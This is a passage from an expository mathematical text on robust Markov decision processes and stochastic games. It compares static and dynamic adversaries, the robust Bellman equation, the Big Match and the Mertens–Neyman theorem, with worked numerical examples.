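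Bäuerle and Glauner also present their example as a counterexample to earlier results on swapping the order in robust Markov decision processes with finitely many states and actions. I think it is a counterexample only if the adversary must use the same $p$ for every action. That restriction is realistic when a single unknown quantity, such as the strength of the wind, affects the outcome of several actions. The adversary's choices are then not independent across actions, so He and Parker's theorem does not apply.

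## An adversary that must keep one rule throughout

A static adversary must keep one transition rule throughout play, while a dynamic one may choose again at every step. *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability*, by Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, describes a delivery drone that drifts off course with a probability its controller does not know. If a dented blade causes the drift, the probability is fixed and the adversary is static. If the wind causes it, the probability may differ each time the drone passes the same spot, and the adversary is dynamic.

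Working backwards gives the value against a dynamic adversary, because the formula takes a new minimum at every step. A dynamic adversary can choose the same rule every time, so the controller's guarantee against it is never higher than against a static adversary with the same set of rules. The backward calculation therefore never overstates the guarantee against a static adversary, but it may understate it by a lot. *Robust dynamic programming* (Iyengar, 2002) points out that in many applications the transition probabilities are fixed and the controller has only estimated them to within a set, which makes the dynamic model inappropriate.

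### Learning the rule from one transition

Grand-Clément uses an example with three states: start, good and bad. In the start state, the controller picks action 1 or action 2, and play moves to the good or the bad state, from which it always returns to the start. The controller earns 1 in every round in the good state and nothing otherwise. Under the first of two possible transition rules, action 1 leads to the good state and action 2 to the bad one, and the second rule reverses this. The adversary picks the rule without seeing the controller's current action. Let $\gamma=0.9$.

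Only odd-numbered rounds can earn anything. A controller that reached the good state every time would get

$$\gamma+\gamma^3+\gamma^5+\cdots=\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma^2}=\frac{0.9}{0.19}\approx4.74.$$

Suppose first that the adversary is dynamic. If the controller tosses a coin at every visit to the start, it reaches the good state half the time, whatever the adversary does, and guarantees itself half of this total, about 2.37. It can't guarantee more, because an adversary who knows the controller's strategy can always pick the rule under which the controller's more likely action leads to the bad state. The nested calculation also gives 2.37.

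If the adversary is static, the controller can toss a coin once and look at the result. If action 1 led to the good state or action 2 led to the bad one, the first rule is in force and the controller plays action 1 forever. Otherwise it plays action 2 forever. It loses half of the first reward on average and nothing after that, so it secures

$$\frac{\gamma}{2}+\frac{\gamma^3}{1-\gamma^2}\approx0.45+3.84=4.29.$$

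No strategy guarantees a total above about 4.29. If a fair coin picked the rule, any first action would succeed with probability 1/2, so the average total over the two rules is at most 4.29. The worse of the two totals cannot exceed this average, so the lower committed value is about 4.29. The upper committed value is about 4.74, because a controller that knows the rule in advance never chooses an action that fails.

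The controller loses less than half of one reward by not knowing the rule, however long the game effectively lasts. With $\gamma=0.99$, the committed values are about 49.25 and 49.75, while the dynamic value is 24.87. A controller that relied on the backward calculation would toss a coin at every step and give up almost half of what it could secure.

If the adversary may also keep a mixture of the two rules, both committed values fall to 2.37, and the dynamic value stays at 2.37. Under the even mixture, both actions lead to the good state with probability 1/2, so the controller earns 2.37 whatever it does and has nothing to learn.

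Keeping the even mixture is different from tossing a coin once to decide which of the two rules to keep. After a single toss, the adversary keeps one of the original rules, and the first transition still reveals which one.

| What the adversary may do | Controller commits first | Adversary commits first |
|---|---|---|
| Choose one of the two rules again at every step | 2.37 | 4.74 |
| Keep one of the two rules | 4.29 | 4.74 |
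| Draw one of the two rules at random, then keep it | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| Keep any mixture of the two rules | 2.37 | 2.37 |

The figure in the first row is 4.74 because the adversary's strategy here assigns one of the two rules to every history, so a controller that knows the strategy knows each rule before it acts.

The learning strategy works only if the adversary is static. The controller's actions are predictable after the first transition, so a dynamic adversary can send play to the bad state at every later visit, leaving the controller with a total of 0.45. Using such a strategy therefore requires good reason to believe that the unknown probabilities stay fixed.

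### Iyengar's lemma

The coin-tossing strategy earns 2.37 against both kinds of adversary. Iyengar proved more generally that a stationary strategy for the controller has the same worst-case total against a static adversary as against a dynamic one. The result applies when the adversary has a set $\mathcal P(s,a)$ of possible next-state distributions for each state and action, and may choose from each set separately.

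For simplicity, let the strategy be deterministic and play $\sigma(s)$ in state $s$. Let $V(s)$ be its worst-case total from $s$ against a dynamic adversary, so that

$$V(s)=\inf_{p\in\mathcal P(s,\sigma(s))}\mathbb E_p\big[r+\gamma V(s')\big].$$

For each state, choose a distribution $p_s$ that comes within $\varepsilon$ of this infimum. These distributions form a static rule. Let $\hat V(s)$ be the controller's total if the adversary keeps this rule forever, so that $\hat V(s)=\mathbb E_{p_s}[r+\gamma\hat V(s')]$. Subtracting gives

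$$\hat V(s)-V(s)\le\gamma\,\mathbb E_{p_s}\big[\hat V(s')-V(s')\big]+\varepsilon.$$

If $D$ is the largest difference at any state, then $D\le\gamma D+\varepsilon$, so $D\le\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. A static adversary can therefore get arbitrarily close to the dynamic worst case, but cannot do better.

A stationary controller becomes part of the environment, so the adversary faces a one-person decision problem in which the current state contains everything relevant. Such a problem has a stationary solution within $\varepsilon$ of optimal. The lemma covers every stationary strategy, not only the best one, and does not require the sets to be convex. The same argument works when the controller randomises and the adversary chooses for each state rather than for each state and action.

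If the controller has a memory, the adversary's best choice may depend on what the controller remembers, and a static rule can't take that into account. For example, suppose the start state offers a gamble and a safe action. The adversary decides whether the gamble leads to the good state or the bad one, and the safe action leads to a third state that pays 0.6. Play returns to the start as before, and $\gamma$ is again 0.9. Suppose the controller gambles once, then keeps gambling if it reached the good state and plays safe forever if it did not. The worst static rule makes every gamble fail, which leaves the controller with $0.6\cdot3.84\approx2.30$. A dynamic adversary can reduce this to 0.90 by letting the first gamble succeed and making all later ones fail.

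In this example, though, memory does not raise the best guarantee. Always playing safe guarantees $0.6\cdot4.74\approx2.84$ against either adversary, and no strategy can get more than that against a static rule under which gambles always fail.

In Iyengar's setting, the adversary can choose separately for every state and action. For any small error, it then has a static rule under which no strategy, with or without memory, earns more than the best guarantee of a stationary strategy plus that error. Memory therefore cannot raise the guarantee, though it may earn more if the adversary keeps a different rule. Iyengar remarks that stationary strategies are not optimal against a static adversary, and recommends universal strategies, which adapt to what they observe. For the worst-case total, the remark is too strong. In the three-state example, by contrast, the adversary had to choose for both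 actions together. Making one action bad made the other good, so no single rule was bad for every strategy.

### Three times at which a dynamic adversary can choose

Let $\mathcal P$ be the set of allowed transition rules. A dynamic adversary chooses from $\mathcal P$ at one of the three times described earlier, and the time determines what it picks. Grand-Clément defines the options as follows.

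| The adversary chooses | What it picks | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| after the action | one distribution of the next state | some rule in $\mathcal P$ has this distribution for the current state and action |
| after the state | a distribution for each action in the current state | all of them come from the same rule in $\mathcal P$ |
| before the state | a distribution for each state and action | together they form a rule in $\mathcal P$ |

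An adversary who chooses after the action never has to use two parts of the same rule together, so any links that $\mathcal P$ imposes between actions or between states have no effect. We can replace $\mathcal P$ by $\mathcal P_{sa}$, the set of all rules assembled by choosing separately for each state and action. Similarly, for an adversary who chooses after the state, we can replace $\mathcal P$ by $\mathcal P_s$, the set of all rules assembled by choosing separately for each state. (These sets are the rectangular extensions of $\mathcal P$.)

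Let $\kappa$ stand for the strategy of a dynamic adversary, and suppose that $\mathcal P$ is compact. Grand-Clément's Theorem 4.5 concerns the adversary who chooses after the action. It states that

$$\sup_{\sigma}\inf_{\kappa}J(\sigma,\kappa)=\max_{\sigma\text{ stationary}}\;\min_{P\in\mathcal P_{sa}}J(\sigma,P).$$

On the left, the controller may use any strategy and the adversary may change the rule at every step. On the right, both must keep one rule throughout. The proof is a chain in which $P$ ranges over $\mathcal P_{sa}$:

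$$\begin{aligned}
\sup_\sigma\inf_P J(\sigma,P)
&\le\inf_P\sup_\sigma J(\sigma,P)\\
&=\inf_P\max_{\sigma\text{ stationary}}J(\sigma,P)\\
&=\max_{\sigma\text{ stationary}}\min_P J(\sigma,P)\\
&=\max_{\sigma\text{ stationary}}\inf_\kappa J(\sigma,\kappa)\\
&\le\sup_\sigma\inf_\kappa J(\sigma,\kappa)\\
&\le\sup_\sigma\inf_P J(\sigma,P).
\end{aligned}$$

The first line is the familiar inequality between the lower and upper committed values. The second holds because fixing $P$ leaves a one-person decision problem, in which stationary strategies suffice. The third follows from the result on endless alternating games, where both players had optimal stationary strategies and the adversary's could depend on the controller's latest action. Such a strategy for the adversary is exactly a rule in $\mathcal P_{sa}$. The fourth is Iyengar's lemma. The fifth holds because the controller has more strategies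 to choose from, and the sixth because a static rule is one of the dynamic adversary's strategies. The first and last terms of the chain are the same, so all its terms are equal.

The chain proves more than the theorem states, because it shows that if the adversary can choose separately for each state and action, the guarantee does not depend on whether the adversary is static or dynamic, whether the controller has a memory, or who commits first.

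Theorem 4.6 is the corresponding result for an adversary who chooses after the state but before the action:

$$\sup_{\sigma}\inf_{\kappa}J(\sigma,\kappa)=\max_{\sigma\text{ stationary}}\;\min_{P\in\mathcal P_{s}}J(\sigma,P).$$

Memory does not help the controller here, because at every history the adversary knows the distribution from which the controller will draw its next action and can pick the response that is worst for the controller. If $\mathcal P_s$ is also convex, both sides equal $\sup_\sigma\min_{P\in\mathcal P_s}J(\sigma,P)$, the best guarantee against a static adversary. The chain above also proves this, with Sion's theorem justifying the swap in the third line. Without convexity, they can differ. In the three-state example, with only two rules, the dynamic value is 2.37, but the controller can secure 4.29 against a static adversary.

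In that example, an adversary who chooses after seeing the action can always send play to the bad state, so the value is 0. If it sees only the state, the value is 2.37. The value is the same if it chooses before seeing the state, because it knows that play is in the start state in every even round.

### Choosing before the state is known

If the rules in $\mathcal P$ link different states, an adversary who must choose before seeing the state is weaker than one who can wait. Static and dynamic adversaries may then differ even against a controller who has nothing to decide.

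In this example, there are two states, 0 and 1, and the controller has a single action. The controller earns 1 whenever the state stays the same and 0 whenever it changes. One rule moves play to state 0 from either state, another moves it to state 1 from either state, and the adversary may use any mixture of the two. Play starts in state 0.

A dynamic adversary sends play to state 1, then to state 0, then to state 1 again, and so on. The state changes in every round and the controller gets 0. A static adversary has to keep one probability $q$ of going to state 0. In the first round, the state stays the same with probability $q$. In every later round, the current and next states are independent draws, which agree with probability $q^2+(1-q)^2$. With $\gamma=0.9$, the later rounds have a total weight of $0.9/0.1=9$, so the controller gets

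$$q+9\big[q^2+(1-q)^2\big]=9-17q+18q^2.$$

The static adversary minimises this at $q=17/36$, where it equals $9-289/72\approx4.99$.

The gap between 0 and 4.99 is consistent with Iyengar's lemma, even though the controller's only strategy is stationary. The lemma requires that the adversary can choose separately at each state, and here the same $q$ applies at both. If the adversary could choose separately, it could also force 0 by keeping the static rule "from 0 go to 1, from 1 go to 0".

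An adversary who chooses before the state is revealed can still keep track of which state play is probably in. Grand-Clément shows that, against a stationary controller, the adversary has an optimal strategy that depends only on its current belief, which is the probability distribution of the present state given the last state, the last action and the rule it chose. In this example, the worst-case total is the smaller of the two probabilities in the initial belief. If a fair coin picks the first state, the adversary concedes 1/2 in the first round and nothing afterwards, because from then on it can send play to a known state.

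The controller may also need a rule that changes with time. The earlier example, where it secured 3/10 with one rule and 5/16 with two, has states 0 and 1 and two states where play ends. A coin flip picks the starting state, and the controller earns 1 if it reaches the good end from state 0. Action 1 reaches it under the adversary's first rule, and action 2 under the second. From state 1, the first rule ends play with no reward, but the second moves play to state 0 for another attempt.

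The second rule thus has a disadvantage for the adversary in the first round, when play may be in state 1. The controller therefore prepares more for the first rule and plays action 1 with probability 5/8. By the second round, the adversary knows that any continuing play is in state 0, and the controller's best probability for action 1 is 1/2. With $\gamma=\tfrac12$, this gives 5/16. A stationary strategy must use the same probability in every round, and the best one plays action 1 with probability 3/5.

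A static adversary is weaker than a dynamic one, but finding its worst rule for the controller can be harder. Grand-Clément proves this with a graph problem. The states are the $n$ points of a graph, the controller has only one action, and it earns 1 in each round it spends at the starting point. A rule may move play only along the graph's edges, and the probabilities of moving into each point must add up to 1. Under such a rule, the average time between visits to the starting point is at most $n$ rounds. The controller's total is therefore at least $1/(1-\gamma^n)$, and the adversary can hold it to this figure if and only if some closed route visits every point once. Deciding whether a graph has such a route is NP-hard, so a polynomial-time method for finding the worst static rule would prove that P equals NP.

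### Which combinations satisfy the step-by-step equation

Wang and colleagues work through the possible combinations of memory for the two players. Each player's strategy may use the full history, be Markov or be stationary. In each case they ask whether the lower committed value satisfies the robust Bellman equation, which is the step-by-step equation for this problem:

$$u(s)=\sup_{x\in Q}\;\inf_{p\in\mathcal P_s}\;\sum_a x(a)\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid a)\,u(s')\Big].$$

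Here $Q$ is the set of distributions over actions that the controller may use. If the controller may not randomise, each distribution in $Q$ puts probability 1 on a single action. The set $\mathcal P_s$ contains the adversary's options in state $s$, each of which gives a next-state distribution for every action. The adversary chooses separately at each state. The equation always has exactly one solution, $u^*$.

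Each of the four settings has nine combinations of memory, which makes 36 cases. The equation gives the right value in all nine cases in two of the settings. In the first, the adversary can choose separately for each action as well, and the result holds whether or not the controller may randomise. In the second, $\mathcal P_s$ is convex and compact, and the controller may randomise. The following table covers the other two settings. In one, $\mathcal P_s$ is not convex but the controller may randomise. In the other, the controller may not randomise, and $\mathcal P_s$ may be convex or not.

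| | Adversary uses full history | Adversary is Markov | Adversary is stationary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller uses full history | holds in both | fails if the controller may not randomise | fails in both |
| Controller is Markov | holds in both | holds in both | fails in both |
| Controller is stationary | holds in both | holds in both | holds in both |

In total, the equation is right in 31 cases and wrong in 5.

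The six cases that hold in both settings are those where the adversary uses at least as much information as the controller. Wang and colleagues derive them from the facts that the equation holds when both players have the same kind of memory and that $u^*$ is never above the controller's guarantee. If the controller is Markov and the adversary uses the full history, the controller has fewer strategies than when both use the full history, so its guarantee is at most $u^*$. The guarantee is also at least $u^*$, so the two are equal. The other cases with unequal information follow in the same way.

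In one case in the table, where a controller with full history faces a Markov adversary, the result depends on whether the controller may randomise. An adversary that knows the controller's strategy can calculate, for each round and state, the probability of each controller action, averaged over all the histories that lead there. If it makes the choice that is worst for the controller against this average distribution, it holds the controller to $u^*$, up to an arbitrarily small error. The equation's supremum covers the average distribution if $Q$ is convex. If the controller may not randomise, the argument fails because the average of several single actions is usually not a single action.

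Wang and colleagues show that the equation fails there by adding two opening rounds to a version of the three-state example in which the bad state pays $-1$. Play passes through one of two rooms, each with probability 1/2, before reaching the start. The equation assumes that the adversary can answer every action with the bad state, so it gives $-\gamma^3/(1-\gamma^2)$, or about $-3.84$ with $\gamma=0.9$. But a controller that remembers the room can use it to randomize, playing action 1 forever after one room and action 2 forever after the other. A Markov adversary does not know which room it was, so the controller's expected payoff is 0.

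In the same example, a deterministic Markov controller can alternate between actions 1 and 2 against an adversary that must keep one rule, possibly a mixture. A rule that makes one action bad makes the other equally good, so successive rewards have opposite signs and the worst total is $-\gamma^3/(1+\gamma^2)$, or about $-0.40$.

The learning strategy in the three-state example explains one of the remaining failures, in which a controller that uses the full history faces a stationary adversary and $\mathcal P_s$ is not convex. The last failure involves a Markov controller that randomises. In the example of this failure, $\gamma=0.8$ and play starts in a state where the controller has two actions and earns nothing. Play may then move to a state worth 3 or a state worth 0, where it stays forever.

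| | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First rule | stay at the start | stay, or go to the state worth 3, with equal probability |
| Second rule | go to the state worth 3 or the state worth 0, with equal probability | stay, or go to the state worth 0, with equal probability |

The equation gives the start a value of 1, which the controller secures by playing action 1 with probability 3/4 each time. But the controller can do better by playing action 1 in the first round, action 2 in the second, and the 3/4 mixture after that. Under the first rule, the second round is then worth $0.8\,(\tfrac12\cdot1+\tfrac12\cdot3)=1.6$ and the whole game is worth $0.8\cdot1.6=1.28$. (Wang and colleagues print 1.44.) Under the second rule, the first round gives $0.8\cdot\tfrac12\cdot3=1.2$, and nothing more follows because action 1 prevents play from remaining at the start. The guarantee is therefore 1.2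 instead of 1.

Wang and colleagues attribute these failures to the controller's ability to learn about the adversary, which fits the three-state example well. But a Markov controller cannot react to what it saw in earlier rounds. It gains by using different actions in turn, because one fixed rule cannot be the worst reply to each of them.

### A test that covers every kind of memory

Often we can avoid going through the cases one by one. Swap the supremum and the infimum in the robust Bellman equation:

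$$u(s)=\inf_{p\in\mathcal P_s}\;\sup_{x\in Q}\;\sum_a x(a)\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid a)\,u(s')\Big].$$

Wang and colleagues prove that if $u^*$ also solves this equation, it is the controller's guarantee for all nine combinations of memory, and the lower and upper committed values are equal in each.

The original equation gives the controller a stationary strategy that secures $u^*$, up to any small error, against every adversary who chooses separately at each state. The swapped equation gives the adversary a static rule that holds every controller to $u^*$, up to the same error, however much the controller remembers. All nine combinations include both, because a stationary strategy is also a Markov strategy and a history-dependent one. Both committed values therefore equal $u^*$, as with the smaller families of strategies discussed earlier.

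After finding $u^*$, we can insert it into the right side of the swapped equation and check whether the result equals $u^*$ at each state, without solving that equation separately. In the three-state example with two rules, $u^*$ is 2.37 at the start. In the swapped equation, the controller knows the rule and reaches the good state for certain, so the right side is $0.9\,(1+0.9\cdot2.37)\approx2.82$ and the test fails. If the adversary may mix the rules, it gives them equal probability, so the right side is $0.9\,(\tfrac12+0.9\cdot2.37)\approx2.37$ and the test succeeds.

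Either of two conditions guarantees success without any calculation. The first is that $Q$ and every $\mathcal P_s$ are convex, and either $Q$ or all the sets $\mathcal P_s$ are compact, so Sion's theorem applies at each state. The second is that the adversary can choose separately for each action and the controller may play any single action with certainty. The adversary's option then contains a reply to every action, and the reply law allows the swap even if neither $Q$ nor $\mathcal P_s$ is convex.

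If the test fails, the equation is still right in the six cases where the adversary uses at least as much information as the controller. It is also right for a controller with full history against a Markov adversary if $Q$ is convex. In the other cases, the guarantee may be higher than $u^*$. A controller facing a static adversary may then have to learn, and a later section describes a strategy for doing so.

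### Simpler strategies against a static adversary

Even if the static and dynamic values are equal, a static adversary can make the controller's task easier. In the Big Match, the controller picks top or bottom in each round while the adversary picks left or right. Bottom pays 0 against left and 1 against right, and play continues. Top fixes the payoff from then on at 1 if the adversary picked left and at 0 if it picked right. If we rescale the total to a weighted average of the rewards, the value is 1/2 for every discount factor.

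The controller's optimal stationary strategy plays top with probability $(1-\gamma)/(2-\gamma)$, so the controller must know $\gamma$ to use it. Grand-Clément and Vieille (2025) point out in *Playing against a stationary opponent* that a controller facing a stationary adversary doesn't need to know $\gamma$. It can choose top or bottom with equal probability in the first round and play bottom in every later round. If the adversary plays left with probability $y$, this strategy earns $y$ when the first move is top and $1-y$ when it is bottom, so its expected payoff is 1/2 for every $y$ and every $\gamma$.

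Against an adversary who can react to the past, no Markov strategy comes arbitrarily close to 1/2 for all discount factors near 1, and no strategy that a finite-state machine can carry out does either.

Grand-Clément and Vieille also study a version in which the adversary has a third action. Markov strategies are no longer good enough against a stationary adversary, but a machine with two internal states is. It plays one distribution over actions for a random length of time and then switches permanently to another, regardless of what the adversary does. They also construct another game where the state changes at most once, but in which the controller has to react to the adversary's past actions to come close to the value for all discount factors near 1, even though the adversary keeps the same rule throughout.

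## Endless play without discounting

With discounting, we could cut off an endless game after $n$ rounds with only a small error if $n$ was large. If the controller instead wants a high long-run average reward, the payoff depends only on the rewards after round $n$, which we would cut off, however large $n$ is.

The step-by-step equation also loses its unique solution. Suppose the controller may stop the game in any round and receive 1/2, or wait, which changes nothing. Without discounting, the value $v$ of this game has to satisfy

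$$v=\max\{\tfrac12,\,v\},$$

and every number from 1/2 upwards does. To choose among them, we need to know what waiting forever pays. If it pays 0, the game is worth 1/2. Even then, a controller that always picks an action attaining the maximum may end up with nothing, because waiting attains it too. With discounting, any such action was safe.

The payoff needs a careful definition because the running average of rewards may never settle. Neyman's *Stochastic Games: Existence of the Minmax* gives an example in which a fair coin chooses between two sequences of rewards. Each sequence alternates between blocks of 1s and blocks of 0s, and one has a 1 wherever the other has a 0. Every block is so much longer than all the earlier blocks combined that it dominates the running average. The expected average is about 1/2 after any number of rounds, but in both sequences the running average keeps swinging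 between nearly 0 and nearly 1, so its lower limit is 0 and its upper limit is 1. Below, the long-run average means the expected lower limit, unless stated otherwise.

### The Big Match

Dean Gillette introduced the Big Match in 1957. Its rules, which came up briefly in the last section, are as follows.

| | Adversary plays left | Adversary plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Controller plays top | 1 in this and every later round | 0 in this and every later round |
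| Controller plays bottom | 0, and play continues | 1, and play continues |

The adversary can hold the controller to an expected average reward of 1/2 by tossing a coin to choose its action in every round. If the controller ever plays top, it permanently fixes the reward at 1 or 0 with equal probability, and if it never does, its average reward is 1/2.

A stationary strategy plays top with the same probability $p$ in every round, and it guarantees the controller only 0. If $p=0$, the adversary plays left forever and the controller earns nothing. If $p>0$, the adversary plays right forever. The controller then eventually plays top with probability 1, which fixes the reward at 0 from then on.

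The stationary strategies that were optimal with discounting do no better. For $\gamma=0.99$, the controller does best to play top with probability 1/101, which guarantees a discounted average of 1/2. If the controller keeps this probability when the discount factor is 0.9999, an adversary who always plays right holds the discounted average to about 0.01.

Changing the probability of playing top from round to round doesn't help either. Suppose the controller's choices don't depend on the adversary's moves. Then for any $\varepsilon>0$ there is a round $T$ such that the probability that the controller first plays top after round $T$ is below $\varepsilon$. The adversary can play right in every round up to and including $T$, and left in every round after that. The reward freezes at 0 if the controller plays top by round $T$, and the long-run average is also 0 if the controller never plays top.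 The average is positive only if the controller first plays top after round $T$, so its expected value is less than $\varepsilon$.

Sion's theorem does not apply when both players are restricted to stationary strategies. If the adversary plays left with probability $y$, the controller gets $y$ for every $p>0$ but $1-y$ for $p=0$. When $y>1/2$, the payoff drops from $y$ to $1-y$ at $p=0$, so it lacks the upper semicontinuity in $p$ that the theorem requires. The lower committed value of this restricted game is 0 and the upper one is 1/2.

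### A strategy that keeps score

David Blackwell and Thomas Ferguson found a strategy in 1968 that secures nearly 1/2. The controller picks a whole number $N$ and starts with a score of $N$. It adds 1 to the score whenever the adversary plays right and subtracts 1 whenever the adversary plays left. When the score is $k$, it plays top with probability

$$\frac{1}{(k+1)^2}.$$

When the score is high, bottom has been giving good payoffs, so the controller has little reason to risk top. The score falls when the adversary often plays left, which is when top gives a good payoff.

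This strategy guarantees a long-run average of at least

$$\frac{N}{2(N+1)}.$$

To prove it, let $f(k)=\dfrac{k}{2(k+1)}$ be the worth of a score of $k$ while play is still open. For $k\ge1$, the expected worth after one more round is

$$\text{left:}\quad \frac{1}{(k+1)^2}+\frac{k(k+2)}{(k+1)^2}\,f(k-1)=f(k),\qquad\quad \text{right:}\quad \frac{k(k+2)}{(k+1)^2}\,f(k+1)=f(k).$$

The adversary therefore cannot change the expected worth by choosing one action or the other. At $k=0$ the controller plays top for certain, and since $f(0)=0$ it has nothing to lose. So after any number of rounds, the probability that the reward is frozen at 1, plus the expected worth of the score if play is open, is at least $f(N)$. As $f$ is always below 1/2,

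$$\Pr(\text{frozen at }1)+\tfrac12\Pr(\text{still open})\;\ge\;\frac{N}{2(N+1)}.$$

While play is open, the score never falls below 0, so the adversary's left moves outnumber its right moves by at most $N$. The average reward over $n$ open rounds is at least $\tfrac12-\tfrac{N}{2n}$. Play that stays open forever therefore yields at least 1/2 in the long run, and the guarantee follows.

Adding up the inequality over the first $n$ rounds also gives a guarantee for finite play. The expected average over those rounds is at least

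$$\frac{N}{2(N+1)}-\frac{N}{2n}.$$

With $N=9$ the long-run guarantee is 0.45, and with $N=99$ it is 0.495. The advantage of the larger $N$ takes longer to appear, since both bounds are 0.4455 after 1,000 rounds.

No strategy secures exactly 1/2. If a strategy sometimes plays top, the adversary can lead play to the first situation in which it might do so, play right once, and toss coins afterwards. The controller then expects $(1-p)/2$, where $p$ is the chance of top in that situation. A strategy that never plays top earns 0 against an adversary who always plays left.

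The lower and upper committed values are therefore both 1/2 when the players may use full strategies. The controller loses at most an arbitrarily small $\varepsilon$ by committing to a full strategy, but loses the entire value by committing to a stationary one. In one-person decision problems with finitely many states and actions, by contrast, an optimal stationary strategy always exists, as *Optimality in different strategy classes in zero-sum stochastic games* points out.

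Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Neyman prove in *The Big Match with a Clock and a Bit of Memory* that the controller can come arbitrarily close to the value with a clock and two memory states. Neither a clock nor a finite memory is enough on its own. *Stochastic Games with Limited Public Memory* (2025) shows that if the adversary can see the contents of the memory, no fixed number of states is enough in the Big Match, even with a clock. It is sufficient, however, for the number of states to grow in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds.

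### The Mertens–Neyman theorem

Jean-François Mertens and Abraham Neyman proved in 1981 that, like the Big Match, every zero-sum stochastic game with finitely many states and actions has a value if both players observe the states and actions. Each starting state $s$ has a number $v(s)$ such that, for every $\varepsilon>0$, the controller has one strategy that secures an average of at least $v(s)-\varepsilon$ in every sufficiently long finite game and in the endless game. The adversary has one strategy that holds the controller to at most $v(s)+\varepsilon$ in the same games, even if the payoff in the endless game is the upper limit of the running average.

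The number $v(s)$ is also the limit of the step-by-step values. The value of the $n$-round game divided by $n$ approaches $v(s)$ as $n$ grows, and so does the discounted value multiplied by $1-\gamma$ as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Working backwards therefore still gives $v(s)$ in the limit, although the strategies it produces may be useless there.

According to Neyman, a good strategy must keep the expected value of future states from falling more than $\varepsilon$ below $v(s_0)$, and it must earn, on average, nearly as much as the values of the states it visits. Together these conditions secure $v(s_0)-2\varepsilon$. In the Big Match, always playing bottom satisfies the first condition, because the game never leaves its starting state, but fails the second against left. Playing top with a fixed positive probability fails the first, because against right the reward eventually becomes 0 permanently.

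The proof meets both conditions by letting the discount factor depend on the past. Let $v_\gamma(s)$ be the discounted value multiplied by $1-\gamma$. In round $t$, the controller plays an optimal distribution for the game with discount factor $\gamma_t$, so that

$$\mathbb E\big[(1-\gamma_t)\,r_t+\gamma_t\,v_{\gamma_t}(s_{t+1})\mid h_t\big]\;\ge\;v_{\gamma_t}(s_t).$$

It also keeps a score $z$, to which it adds the latest reward minus the value of the state, plus $2\varepsilon$. The score may not fall below some large number. One suitable rule sets

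$$1-\gamma_t=\frac{1}{z\,(\ln z)^2}.$$

The controller becomes more patient when it has earned more than expected and less patient when it has fallen behind. In the Big Match, the optimal probability of playing top is roughly $1-\gamma$ when $\gamma$ is near 1, so under this rule the controller plays top less often as its score rises, much as it does under Blackwell and Ferguson's.

The theorem requires finitely many states. In another of Neyman's examples, a single player chooses at the start between the two sequences of long blocks described above. If play stops at the end of a block, the player can get an average close to 1 by choosing the sequence in which that block consists of ones. For some other lengths, neither choice gives much more than 1/2. The values of the finite games therefore have no limit as the length grows, so $v(s)$ does not exist.

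The controller can still secure $v(s)-\varepsilon$ against a static adversary, since the theorem covers static opponents too. The other half of the theorem does not carry over, because the adversary's strategy there may depend on the past, and a static adversary may have no strategy that does as well.

Exchanging the roles in the Big Match shows this. The adversary now plays top or bottom, the controller plays left or right, and the controller's reward is 1 minus the reward in the table. The value is still 1/2 if both players may use full strategies. Now suppose the adversary must play top with the same probability $p$ at every stage. A controller that knows $p$ gets 1 by always playing left if $p=0$ and always playing right otherwise, so the upper committed value is 1. A controller that does not know $p$ can secure at most 1/2, which it does by tossing coins, so the order of commitment now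 makes a difference of 1/2. The controller cannot secure more because it sees only bottom while play is open, and so cannot distinguish $p=0$, where it should play left, from a tiny positive $p$, where it should play right.

### Alternating play when the whole path matters

An endless game can have a payoff other than an average. For example, the controller may want to visit a certain state infinitely often, or never to visit it twice in a row. Written out step by step, such a game is an endless sequence of maxima and minima, with no last move from which to work backwards.

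The first case is an alternating game without chance, where the controller wins if the infinite path belongs to some set $A$ and the adversary wins otherwise. A winning strategy beats every strategy of the opponent. If either player has a winning strategy, the lower and upper committed values are both 1 or both 0. If neither has one, the lower value is 0 and the upper value is 1.

David Gale and Frank Stewart showed in 1953 that one player has a winning strategy if every win for the controller is settled after finitely many moves. Suppose the controller has no winning strategy at the start. Then the adversary can answer any move with a reply that leaves the controller without a winning strategy. Otherwise, the controller could make some move and have a winning strategy after every reply, so it would have had one from the start. If the adversary always chooses such a reply, play never reaches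 a position where the controller has already won, so the adversary wins. Gale and Stewart also used the axiom of choice to construct a set $A$ for which neither player has a winning strategy.

Donald Martin's 1975 determinacy theorem rules this out for every Borel set. A Borel set is one we can build by starting with events that are settled in finite time and repeatedly taking complements, countable unions and countable intersections. The set of paths that visit state $s$ infinitely often is Borel, because it contains exactly the paths where for every round $n$ there is a later round in which play is in $s$. The set of paths whose running average has a lower limit of at least 1/2 is also Borel. The theorem covers almost any winning condition that arises in practice.

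Martin extended the result in 1998 to simultaneous moves with finitely many actions and any bounded Borel payoff, provided the players may randomise. Ashok Maitra and William Sudderth proved it for stochastic games. With alternating moves and finitely many actions, players can come within $\varepsilon$ of the value using deterministic strategies. These theorems show that the order of commitment doesn't matter, but they don't provide a practical way to calculate the value or the strategies, which may have to depend on the entire history of play.

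### Step-by-step evaluation with least and greatest solutions

For games with finitely many states, McIver and Morgan give both the calculation and simple strategies. They describe a turn-based game by a formula in the quantitative mu-calculus, a logic whose formulas have values between 0 and 1 rather than true or false. A formula can contain choices for either player, chance moves, final payoffs, and two kinds of repetition, written $\mu$ and $\nu$. If play never ends, exactly one repetition recurs forever, in a sense they define. The controller gets 0 if that repetition is a $\mu$ and 1 if it is a $\nu$.

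The step-by-step evaluation works as before, except that it takes the least solution of the resulting equation at a $\mu$ and the greatest at a $\nu$. The game of stopping or waiting shows why. Within the permitted range, the solutions of its equation $v=\max\{\tfrac12,v\}$ are all the numbers from 1/2 to 1. The value is the least solution, 1/2, if waiting forever has payoff 0, and the greatest, 1, if it has payoff 1. Applying the right side repeatedly gives the least solution if we start from 0 and the greatest if we start from 1.

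More complicated goals need one repetition inside another. To visit a good state infinitely often, the controller has to reach it after finitely many rounds, which is a $\mu$, and keep doing so forever, which is a $\nu$ around it. McIver and Morgan's theorem that both committed values equal the step-by-step evaluation allows any nesting of $\mu$ and $\nu$, whereas a similar result that Hugh Everett proved in 1957 covers games with a single level of repetition. Both players also have optimal strategies without memory.

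"Without memory" here means that the player makes the same choice whenever the same position recurs. A position consists of the state and the current place in the formula, which may add information. In the investor's game described earlier, for example, the place shows whether the market may bar him this month.

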